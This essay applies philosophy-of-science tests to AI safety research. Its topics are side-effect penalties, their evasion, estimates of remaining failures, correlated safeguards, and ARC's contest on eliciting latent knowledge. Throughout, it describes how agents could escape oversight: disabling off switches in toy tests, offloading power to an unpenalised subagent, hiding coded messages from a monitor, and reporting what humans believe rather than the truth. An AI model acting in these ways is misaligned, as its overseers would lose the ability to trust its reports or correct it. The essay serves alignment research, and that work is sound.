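The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This protects the vase, but once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent loses a point for each of the remaining 18 steps. It scores higher by taking the sushi away before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase would have broken, so the agent now loses 18 points for keeping it intact. It loses only two if it collects its reward and puts the vase back, which is called offsetting.

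*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is no longer penalised repeatedly for a vase it saved earlier, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But it isn't penalised for putting it back either, because the vase is still intact just after that action, and by the time it breaks, it would also break in the baseline. The agent would therefore put the vase back if offered one point of reward.

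Inaction rollouts deal with such delayed effects. After each action, a model of the world makes two predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, one with the action and one without it. In the table, the agent loses one point if the two predictions end differently. It loses a point for lifting the vase and another for putting it back. This is the only row in which the agent prefers the right behavior on both belts.

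Each of these patches covers more than the case that prompted it. The inaction baseline should stop an agent from interfering with any process it didn't start, such as a customer eating lunch or the hands of a clock moving. The stepwise baseline removes the reason for offsetting in general, and it also lets other people respond to what the agent has done. Both changes followed from the plan to test the baseline separately from the measure.

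The series looks less impressive by the standard Lakatos applied to Carnap. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0, for the bad behavior the environment was built to reveal, to 1, for the desired behavior. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in their sushi world and 0.98 in their vase world. Agents with the more sophisticated penalties scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, and agents with most of the penalties scored 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline. Much of the later work went into removing interference and offsetting, which were largely problems the penalties had created.

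The rollouts also exposed the assumption that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as a side effect compared with that baseline. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to define a safe default for every task, which is some of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save.

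### Measuring how much changed

The deviation measure went through its own series of changes. An early candidate was unreachability:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state x to state y, and less if getting there takes time or may fail. But any irreversible action makes the baseline unreachable and incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

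Relative reachability asks instead how many states the agent has put out of reach, averaged over all the states in the set S:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box to the right leaves eight states reachable, while pushing it into a corner leaves three. If time doesn't matter, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.7. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases, so the agent would take whichever route was shorter.

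Krakovna and colleagues ran this test in a small grid. The agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner and scored 0, as did every agent that used unreachability. Relative reachability brought the score close to 1 with every baseline, so here the penalty solved a problem that existed without it. However, the researchers chose β for each environment using scores hidden from the agent, which a designer who doesn't know which side effects matter couldn't do. This makes the successes look a little better than they were, and the failures more convincing, because they remained even at the best setting.

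Attainable utility preservation, the method in the paper by Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal alone. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

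The scale is usually the total the agent could earn after doing nothing, Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ plays the role of β. Suppose a factory robot could earn 6 points on one auxiliary goal and 4 on another, so the scale is 10. The penalty is 3/10 if the robot breaks a machine and the second figure falls to 1, or if it seizes a new machine and the first figure rises to 9. With λ at 0.67, either action reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2 points, compared with the 1 point it earns for finishing its task.

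Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable may seem strange, but it can discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If a robot expects someone to switch it off, hiding in the factory would leave it more capable than doing nothing. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it wouldn't discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar case with the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change didn't. The difference disappeared in another environment where the interruption froze the agent instead of ending the episode, so the fix depends on how shutdown works.

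Turner and colleagues' most surprising result was that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects, even though the goals contained no information about vases, boxes or people. If unrelated goals had nothing in common, the researchers would have needed an enormous number before one happened to work. Breaking things apparently interferes with so many goals that protecting a few arbitrary ones also protects others, including the one the designers meant to specify.

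This is the closest the programme came to a confirmed novel prediction like that of Neptune. The result went beyond the cases that had prompted the patch, and it held up in a harder test. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single random goal in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. Krakovna and colleagues had warned that exact relative reachability was impractical outside small grids, so this was also progress towards a usable method.

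Delayed effects remained a problem. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, and each step of delay multiplies a point's value by γ = 0.996. An agent that disables its off switch can expect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. An agent that does nothing now can expect 249, because it could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty is the difference between these two figures, which is 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. The simplest version of the method, which has no model of the world, therefore disabled the switch.

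Rollouts compare an agent that remains on with one that has shut down, so the penalty is large. The planning agents in that paper looked ahead only as far as step 9, so they would have missed any later harm. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this with a formula that compares the two rollouts at every later step and gives distant steps less weight. But the agent now needs a model that can predict the distant consequences of doing nothing, which is hard in almost any setting other than an easy one like a conveyor belt.

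### Escape through a subagent

In his early 2020 series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong found a more basic problem. The attainable utility penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the agent builds a second agent that pursues the original goal with no penalty. The first agent can then do nothing forever, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the second changes the world without restriction.

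The first agent may even be able to keep acting. A powerful subagent can arrange things so that its builder would do equally well on every auxiliary goal after any action, for instance by promising to undo any advantage the builder gains. Then Qᵢ(s, a) is about the same as Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every action, and the penalty is close to zero.

The builder still has to create the subagent without incurring a large penalty. Armstrong thought this was probably possible with attainable utility, and that the subagent would then mostly neutralize the penalty. Relative reachability did better under the inaction baseline, because a measure that counts only lost abilities gives the builder less to gain from a subagent that limits them. An older measure of Armstrong's, based on a huge number of questions about the state of the world, was also robust. It doesn't refer to the agent's abilities, so the builder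 can't evade it by changing them.

The penalty failed because it relied on an unstated assumption that an agent's own power is a good measure of all the power working toward its goal. *Proofs and Refutations* calls such an assumption a hidden lemma. Its failure also puts two patches in conflict. Counting gains as well as losses was meant to stop the agent from resisting shutdown, but it also gives the agent a reason to place its power in another agent, where the penalty doesn't count it.

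Turner replied within days of Armstrong's summary post. He proposed dropping the random goals and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. Building a subagent that pursues that goal would increase the quantity the penalty measures. The patch is reasonable because it addresses the cause of the problem and follows from the programme's plan. But the off-switch calculation applies here too. If the agent could build the subagent one step later, doing nothing now barely lowers its prospects, so a one-step comparison between building and doing nothing gives only a small penalty. The patch therefore needs rollouts or something like them, which require a model of what a powerful subagent would do.

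After that, the most fruitful work moved away from the penalty. The success of the random goals suggested that many goals depend on a common resource, which Turner identified as power. He and several colleagues then proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. Turner discussed this work and the penalty together on AXRP in 2021, and his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the penalty as part of the study of power. By Shimi's standard, the mistakes were very productive.

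Turner has since added a warning to his early posts on the subject. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, because in training, reward mostly strengthens whatever computations led to it. If that's right, putting a penalty in the reward may not make the trained system care about avoiding it, just as training a model with a good grader may not make it care about honesty. This objection concerns the programme's hard core, and no new baseline would answer it.

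The formula has survived in a different role. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. An AI agent proposes several actions, and each one pays a penalty for every overseer whose score for it differs from that overseer's score for a safe default. The strength of the penalty adjusts itself:

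λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is 1 if the last action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the violation rate stayed close to the target.

This answers an old complaint that designers had no principled way to choose λ. It also gives up the original hard core, because it now depends on overseers who can recognize violations. An overseer can object to building a subagent only if it understands what the agent is doing. And a limit on the average rate of violations helps little if the first one is irreversible. The method is mostly useful for supervising agents whose mistakes people can detect and tolerate.

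The original programme progressed until about 2020 and then slowed down. It had one striking success and several sound fixes for problems it had created itself, but it had no tested fix for one way an agent could evade the penalty. That record is fairly good for a method meant to keep a simple robot from breaking things, but poor for one meant to restrain a highly capable AI.

### Feyerabend's time limit and Laudan's count

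Lakatos allowed that a programme judged degenerating can recover, and he set no time limit. His friend, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, concluded that the test never requires scientists to abandon a programme. If scientists did treat it as a rule for when to stop, they would give up some programmes that were about to succeed.

This objection has some historical support. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. The chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless in 1860, after years of measurements that didn't fit. The idea recovered only after 1910, when physicists realized that atoms can be chemically identical and still differ in weight. With Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach made a similar mistake when he judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years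 later, researchers found large IQ differences between generations of the same families, which heredity couldn't explain.

Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling people what to work on. He thought it could be rational to stick with a degenerating programme, as long as people didn't deceive themselves about the risk, publicly recorded its successes and failures, and admitted how bad its record was. He also said that journals should reject papers from such programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them. These sanctions make the test harder to ignore, but they also revive Feyerabend's worry, since a programme without money or readers has little chance to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unresolved.

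The reply works better for safeguards than for physics, because working on an idea and relying on it are separate decisions. A researcher can reasonably bet that side-effect penalties will recover, but a company choosing a safeguard for a system it is releasing this year needs to know how well the penalties work now. Krakovna and colleagues set a good example of public scorekeeping by reporting which combinations of baseline and measure failed in each environment, including failures of their own measure, and by saying that there might be bad incentives they hadn't considered.

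Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, proposed a different test in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), one that doesn't require novel predictions. It credits a research tradition for the problems it solves, weighted by their importance, and counts against it the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it leaves or creates. Laudan also thought it could be reasonable to pursue a tradition that was solving problems quickly, even if an older rival had a better overall record. Peter Godfrey-Smith compares the two accounts in *Lecture 14* (2020) and prefers Laudan's.

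Laudan's method suits engineering, where solving a problem is valuable whether or not the solution surprised anyone. Relative reachability gets full credit for keeping the box out of the corner, although its designers had that kind of failure in mind. Interference and offsetting add roughly nothing to the count of solved problems, because the penalties first caused them and then removed them. The success with five random goals counts as a solved problem but gets no extra credit for being surprising, which seems a loss, since the surprise led to the theorems about power.

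The total then depends on how much weight each problem gets. The subagent problem hardly matters for a cleaning robot that can't build anything, so the penalties show a net gain there. If an AI can write and run other programs, however, that problem could outweigh everything the penalties have solved.

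## What the length of a list of patches tells us

Laudan's count needs somebody to weigh every problem. The length of a scheme's list of patches is easier to observe, but a growing list can be a good sign as well as a bad one. The kernel of the Linux operating system has a growing list of the good kind. In *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), the Russian site Linux.org.ru reports that versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued security flaws each. Version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and version 7.2 more than 1,500. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, hinted that tools had recently become better at finding bugs, so the rise doesn't mean that the code got worse.

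Yudkowsky's programmers also had a growing list of patches, and their story ended in disaster. Four measures can help tell the two situations apart, though each can mislead.

### The cost of exceptions

Suppose designers describe forbidden actions in a language that distinguishes 1,024 kinds. Naming one kind takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a list of 20 exceptions takes 200 bits. If a single rule covers all 20 and takes 60 bits to write down, it is a much shorter description of what went wrong. The quantity to compare is the total length

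L = L(rule) + L(exceptions that the rule still needs)

The second term matters because a rule can be too broad. If the 60-bit rule also forbids five harmless actions, the designers have to list those as exceptions, and the total rises to 110 bits. With 15 exceptions, the total would be 210 bits, and the plain list would be shorter.

By this measure, a growing list of patches is a bad sign if every new failure adds another 10 bits, but a sign of maturity if the designers have found a rule that already covers most new failures. Listing six exceptions takes as many bits as stating the rule, so designers with a short list have little reason to look for one.

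The result depends heavily on the language. For example, the order of the 20 exceptions doesn't matter, so a code that ignored it would save about 61 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20!), more than the whole rule takes up. The shortest description can also be wrong, as "Reward comes from the button" is, even though it fits every example. And if Yudkowsky is right that human values have many independent parts, some lists are long because the thing they describe is complicated.

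### Assumptions that all have to hold

A patch may work only if some further assumption is true. If the case for a scheme needs k independent assumptions, the chance that all of them hold is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The case for training an AI with the latest debate protocols needs at least five assumptions. It assumes that honest arguments are stable, an honest debater can break the question into parts, the debaters are about equally capable, training reaches the honest equilibrium, and judges answer simple questions correctly. If each assumption independently has a 70% chance of being true (a made-up figure), the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

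The argument for the scheme has a 17% chance of being sound. The scheme might still work if the argument fails, as Lakatos's local counterexamples show, so its chance of success is at least 17%.

More patches don't always mean more assumptions, and a patch that adds assumptions can still make a scheme more likely to work. Suppose a scheme relies on an assumption with a 30% chance of being true, and a patch replaces it with two independent assumptions that each have a 90% chance. The chance that this part of the argument holds rises from 30% to 81%. Cross-examination was a helpful patch because it made debaters keep to one meaning, which the scheme had previously assumed they would do.

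The formula's weak point is that it treats the assumptions as independent. If the first has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the other four has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46%. Yudkowsky has warned that people can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and forgetting that later stages can be more likely once the earlier ones are true.

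The same arithmetic applies to critics' failure stories. A story with five steps, each 70% likely, also has only a 17% chance of coming true. But with ten independent stories like that, there is an 84% chance that at least one comes true, so a scheme can be likely to fail even if each story against it is unlikely.

### Fitting old failures and predicting new ones

Bayesian model comparison brings these two measures together. It compares hypotheses A and B by

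P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

Extra assumptions lower a hypothesis's prior probability, P(A) or P(B). If description length sets the prior, each extra bit halves it. The list is 140 bits longer than the rule, so if both explained the failures equally well, the odds would then be 2¹⁴⁰ to 1 in favor of the rule. Odds that extreme aren't credible, because a change of code can change the length by 61 bits.

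The last factor penalizes flexibility. Suppose a set of tests could come out in eight ways. One scheme's supporters predict one result with 80% confidence. The other scheme's supporters could explain any of the eight with a patch, so in effect they give each a 12.5% chance. If the predicted result occurs, it favors the first scheme by 0.8 / 0.125 = 6.4 to 1, even though the second scheme, once patched, fits the result perfectly.

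The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober arrived at a penalty for complexity without using priors. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point and still predict the next one badly, because it has fitted the random errors in the data as well as the pattern. This is overfitting. Forster and Sober relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which says that under certain conditions you can estimate how well a model will predict new data by

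score = log-likelihood − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. If a model with 2 parameters has a log-likelihood of −50 and one with 12 parameters has −44, their scores are −52 and −56. The simpler model should predict better, although it fits the old data worse. *Bayes not Bust!* (Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, 2007) answers Forster's objections to Bayesian methods with minimum message length, which selects the hypothesis that allows the shortest message stating both the hypothesis and the data. This is close to minimizing the total length L above.

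Akaike's penalty is about random error, whereas a real failure of an AI system is something a good theory should account for. A patch can still overfit by fitting accidental features of the cases found so far. KataGo did this when it learned to beat each attacker it trained against but remained vulnerable to a separately trained one.

A theory accommodates an observation if people used that observation to build the theory. Christopher Hitchcock and Sober used overfitting to explain why a successful prediction seems to support a theory more than accommodation does. They suggested that accommodation is a defect only if the builders' methods didn't guard against overfitting, and that a successful prediction is evidence that those methods did.

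Suppose two teams work on a scheme with 40 known failures. One team sees all 40 and writes patches that handle every one. The other sees only 30 and writes patches that handle those and nine of the ten it hadn't seen. The second team's total is lower, but its record is better evidence about how its patches would handle a forty-first failure. Identical patches would work equally well whichever team wrote them, but how a team arrived at a patch matters because people often can't tell by looking at it whether it is overfitted.

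*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) points out that when a hypothesis comes after the data, the data are less likely to have been manipulated to suit it. A company that has announced that its patch will work has a reason to choose an easy test, so someone outside the company should pick the hidden test cases.

### How often new kinds turn up

Biologists have a related problem when they want to know how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't recorded. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If n is the number of observations and s is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once,

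chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ s / n

If researchers have found 40 counterexamples, and six kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. If 30 kinds had appeared only once, the chance would be about 75%. Both lists have 40 entries, but the first is much closer to complete.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the estimate to software about to be released. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29%, and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 28%. After 100 reports, both were about 0.6%. The estimate, which they describe as an upper bound, is one only on average. With 25 reports, it was too low in nearly half of the simulated samples.

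The estimate holds only when new failures turn up in the same way as those in the sample. A fuzzer, a program that feeds software large amounts of generated input, may keep triggering a bug that no user ever encounters. The method also requires counting how many times each bug was encountered. If a list has one entry per bug, every bug appears to have been found only once, so the estimate is always 100%. Published lists of counterexamples to alignment schemes tend to look like this, because researchers rarely publish an objection that someone has already made.

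Determined critics don't sample plans at random. The estimate will be too high for ordinary use if they deliberately look for new kinds of failure, and too low if they share a blind spot. An AI that optimizes against a scheme violates the sampling assumption more seriously, because it seeks out rare gaps that random sampling would almost never find.

Patching one flaw can also expose others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, since nobody can reach the bugs behind it until someone fixes it. Their estimate applies to the software in its current state, so developers have to collect new reports after fixing such a bug. Similarly, a coding model may not show a second hack until the first stops earning reward, so a low estimate made before the patch doesn't rule out a second hack.

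### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often respond to failures by adding safeguards, so that a failure does harm only if every layer misses it. If five layers each miss 10% of failures independently, together they miss

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If one cause lies behind every miss, the five layers together still miss 10%, and four of them are useless.

A small common cause is enough to spoil the calculation. Let c be the share of failures that defeat every layer, and let q be each layer's independent miss rate for the rest. Then

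share missed by all five = c + (1 − c) × q⁵

Suppose each of five layers misses 10% of failures, and 1% of failures defeat every layer for a shared reason (c = 1%). Each layer then misses about 9.1% of the remaining failures (q = 9.1%). If those other misses are independent, the five layers together miss almost exactly 1% of failures, which is 1,000 times what fully independent layers would miss. A sixth layer barely helps unless it catches the failures that defeat the other five.

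Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for common causes of failure by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The same five conditions could defeat all three of the techniques that take few resources to use today: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail, for instance, if an AI learned early on to deceive its trainers, or if checking its work were about as hard as doing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalized badly from its alignment training.

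Dung and Mai were more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal representations. In their table, bad generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both techniques. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their reading of the literature. It identifies where two techniques might fail together but doesn't estimate how often they would.

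Developers could plant failures to measure how much two safeguards' misses overlap. If each safeguard misses 100 out of 1,000 planted failures, about ten should get past both if the misses are independent. If 60 do, the second safeguard has only reduced the number missed from 100 to 60. Even this result could overstate how well the safeguards would work against an AI that looks for weaknesses, because it would concentrate on failures like those 60.

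Successive patches to one scheme are unlikely to be independent, since the same people usually write them in response to similar failures. In iterated amplification, for example, a developer could add ten more assistants to help the raters, but none of them would be useful in Christiano's second story, where the AI's knowledge can't be broken into explainable pieces.

### When an AI supplies the counterexamples

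The number of flaws found in a program depends mostly on how hard people have searched, so it reveals little about the quality of the code unless you also know how much searching was done. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Nobody had found so many in curl before. Software maintainers already receive more AI-generated bug reports than they can easily read. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) mentions someone who filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes against QEMU, a program that emulates other computers.

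At first, many bug reports made with AI were false. Curl's maintainers stopped paying for bug reports in February 2026 because so many were invented. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

The remaining errors are mostly about how much a flaw matters. In November 2026 a scanner run by Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

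| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something real, but only five were what the scanner reported. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference. The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. An AI critic of an alignment scheme could similarly find a real flaw in the argument for the scheme and wrongly conclude that the scheme fails, or suggest a patch that makes things worse.

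Duplicates are also common because more than one person runs the same tools (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the Linux kernel's developers now handle AI-found bugs in public, because people find the same ones so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

It is tempting to read duplicates as a sign that few failures are left. Ecologists and software engineers estimate a total from the overlap between two independent searches:

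total ≈ (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

If one critic finds 30 counterexamples, another finds 20, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 (30 × 20 / 10). The critics have found 40 between them, so about 20 remain. Suppose instead that both critics are copies of the same AI model and 18 counterexamples are on both lists. The estimated total falls to 33, only one more than the 32 they have already found. But the overlap may be large only because copies of a model tend to find the same counterexamples, so a different model or a human critic would provide a better check.

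When cases are this easy to produce, the number of distinct causes is more informative than the number of cases. An AI could write the earlier example's 80 plans for giving people drugs within seconds, and they would still have one cause. Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing the scheme to remove it, without mentioning any particular case, and counting how many counterexamples disappear. If one such change removes 80, those counterexamples were not separate problems. If it removes only two, the designers have probably misidentified the cause, or the scheme really does have many faults.

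People still have to do much of this sorting. Stenberg quotes an estimate by the company Contrast Security for a scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, not counting any fixes. AI reports about software now often include a working demonstration that a maintainer can run. A failure story about a future AI can't be tested this way, so a persuasive but mistaken one could take a researcher much longer to reject.

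Bennée asks people who use AI to find bugs in QEMU to propose a fix as well, since a fix often makes the problem clearer than pages of text do. Alignment researchers could likewise ask an AI critic for the smallest change to the scheme that would defeat the critic's counterexample. A change that covers only that case suggests that the critic hasn't found the cause. If the critic instead changes one of the scheme's basic assumptions, researchers can check that change against the rest of the list.

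## Counterexamples that defeat a family of schemes: eliciting latent knowledge

Counting causes instead of cases requires deciding when two counterexamples have the same cause. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to do this on a large scale in early 2022, when it offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, and the judges sorted about 90% of them into families. Each family has a counterexample, or a short series of them, that defeats every proposal in it.

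### A diamond and two reporters

In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes some video and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI chooses plans based on how humans rate the predicted videos, so it may choose a plan that fakes the video, as in Christiano's first failure story. But a predictor that correctly predicts the fake video must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

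The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different programs would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator finds what the predictor has concluded about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what the camera will show, then reports what a person watching would believe.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
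|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A robber takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes it | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

If people labeled the last case for the training data, they would get it wrong, and the simulator would score better than the translator.

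ARC tried richer data first. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video truthfully. But the reporter could simulate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would label all those cases correctly and still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands. ARC suspected that better data would never be enough, and it turned to penalties on how the reporter works. Researchers later proved in one formal setting that better data is not enough.

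Since both reporters answer the training questions equally well, training will select the one with the lower penalty. A penalty on complexity favors the translator only when the predictor is small enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world. Suppose this takes 5,000 lines of code, whatever the predictor's size, and the translator needs two lines for each part of the predictor. Training will select the translator if the predictor has 1,000 parts, because the translator then needs only 2,000 lines, but with 100,000 parts it needs 200,000 lines and training will select the simulator.

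### What a proposal had to survive

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the kind of world entrants had to handle. In that world, translation can be extremely complex and slow, while simulating a person is fairly easy. The AI can sometimes tell what people will believe before it knows the truth. The predictor is huge but has a short description, as a simulation of physics might. Some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find.

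A proposal had to work in a world with all of these features, or show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. It qualified for a prize if the breaker had to add something new to the world to defeat it, even if it didn't solve the problem. Later entries also had to survive any new counterexample ARC published during the contest.

ARC awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. It had already considered most of the submitted approaches and was surprised by how many people had arrived at the same ones. The judges admitted that they made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

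### Rewarding informative answers

The last row of the table shows that the translator's answer depends on what really happened, even when the video is the same. To tell the reporters apart, some contestants therefore proposed rewarding those whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

The simulator's answers can easily vary with the predictor's state and still have nothing to do with the diamond. If a person watching the video would assign a 5% chance to a hidden theft, the simulator can use the state as a source of random numbers and report a theft 5% of the time. This counterexample works in the world ARC had already described, so the best of these proposals got only an honorable mention.

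A natural patch is to reward answers for being useful. The designers train a second AI to use the reporter's answers to reconstruct the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. Random answers would be little help. But the reporter could hide coded messages to the second AI in its answers, which is called steganography. For instance, it could choose between "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond", and 20 such choices can encode more than a million messages. ARC thought that such codes were essentially always available, so proposals that they defeated also got only honorable mentions.

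Limiting the reporter to "yes" and "no" stops it from encoding information in its wording, but it could still do so in its answers to questions that people can't check. If there were 20 such questions, each with a 99% chance that the true answer is "yes", honest answers would carry about 0.08 bits of information each, or 1.6 bits in total, while an arbitrary code would carry 20. So contestants also required the answers to be consistent with one another, which makes it much harder to invent them one at a time.

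To get around that, the reporter would have to describe an imaginary world that fits the video and hide its message in details that can't be determined from the video, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The designers could ban irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, many relevant details are also uncertain, including whether any tampering took place. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. It counted the possibility as a new pessimistic assumption about the world and awarded prizes to these proposals. Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on side-effect penalties, was among the winners.

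### Requiring continuity

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing a different penalty, applied when a reporter's answer changes a lot but the predictor's state changes only a little. In a series of robberies, for example, the robber raises a screen with a picture of the diamond on it. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. In the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. The translator reports all ten thefts, but the simulator reports nine and then says that the diamond is safe, although the tenth robbery was almost the same as the ninth.

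A small change in the predictor's state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" to one of them could mean that the diamond is gone. The translator then has to change its answer and incurs the penalty, while the simulator gives the same answer as long as the video looks the same.

Designers might respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example so that its state changes continuously over time. But the world itself can change abruptly. A ball rolling up a hill goes over the top with slightly more momentum and rolls back with slightly less, so a tiny difference now becomes a large one a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that would reliably favor the translator.

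### Limiting what the reporter reads

Of the two reporters, the translator needs the predictor's conclusions about the diamond, while the simulator needs those about the video, which the predictor computes last. In 2021 ARC considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads.

In the counterexample, a cautious robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor can infer that people will see a diamond, but not yet whether there will be one. A reporter that stops once it can infer what people will believe incurs a smaller penalty than one that continues until it can determine whether the diamond is there.

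Several contestants proposed penalizing the number of activations used instead. A similar robbery example defeats this too, because one activation may be enough to establish that the fake video is perfect, while working out the truth also requires several others about the robber. The Alignment Research Center commented that this was technically a new counterexample but had an "identical structure" to the old one, so it was unclear whether such proposals deserved prizes. Most of the proposals, however, had other components that took a more complex counterexample to defeat.

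One such ingredient was to decide in advance which activations the reporter could read for each question, so that it couldn't select convenient ones. But a predictor might store facts in a list, in the order it infers them. The fact about the diamond could be twelfth in one case and four-thousandth in another, so no small fixed set of activations would always include it.

Another idea was to train many reporters, each on a random selection of activations, in the hope that some could translate but not simulate. This fails if there are many ways to find out what the video will show. For example, suppose there are 200 separate groups of five activations, each group is enough for a simulator, and each activation has a 50% chance of being selected. At least one complete group will be selected 99.8% of the time, so nearly all the reporters that could translate could also simulate.

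### Training a sequence of reporters

Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas were among those who won prizes for proposals that start with a simple predictor. If the predictor is simple enough, the translator may be shorter than the simulator, so training would find the translator. The designers then repeatedly make the predictor slightly more complex and adapt the reporter to it, penalizing only the difference between each reporter and the one before. Adjusting a translator slightly should always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

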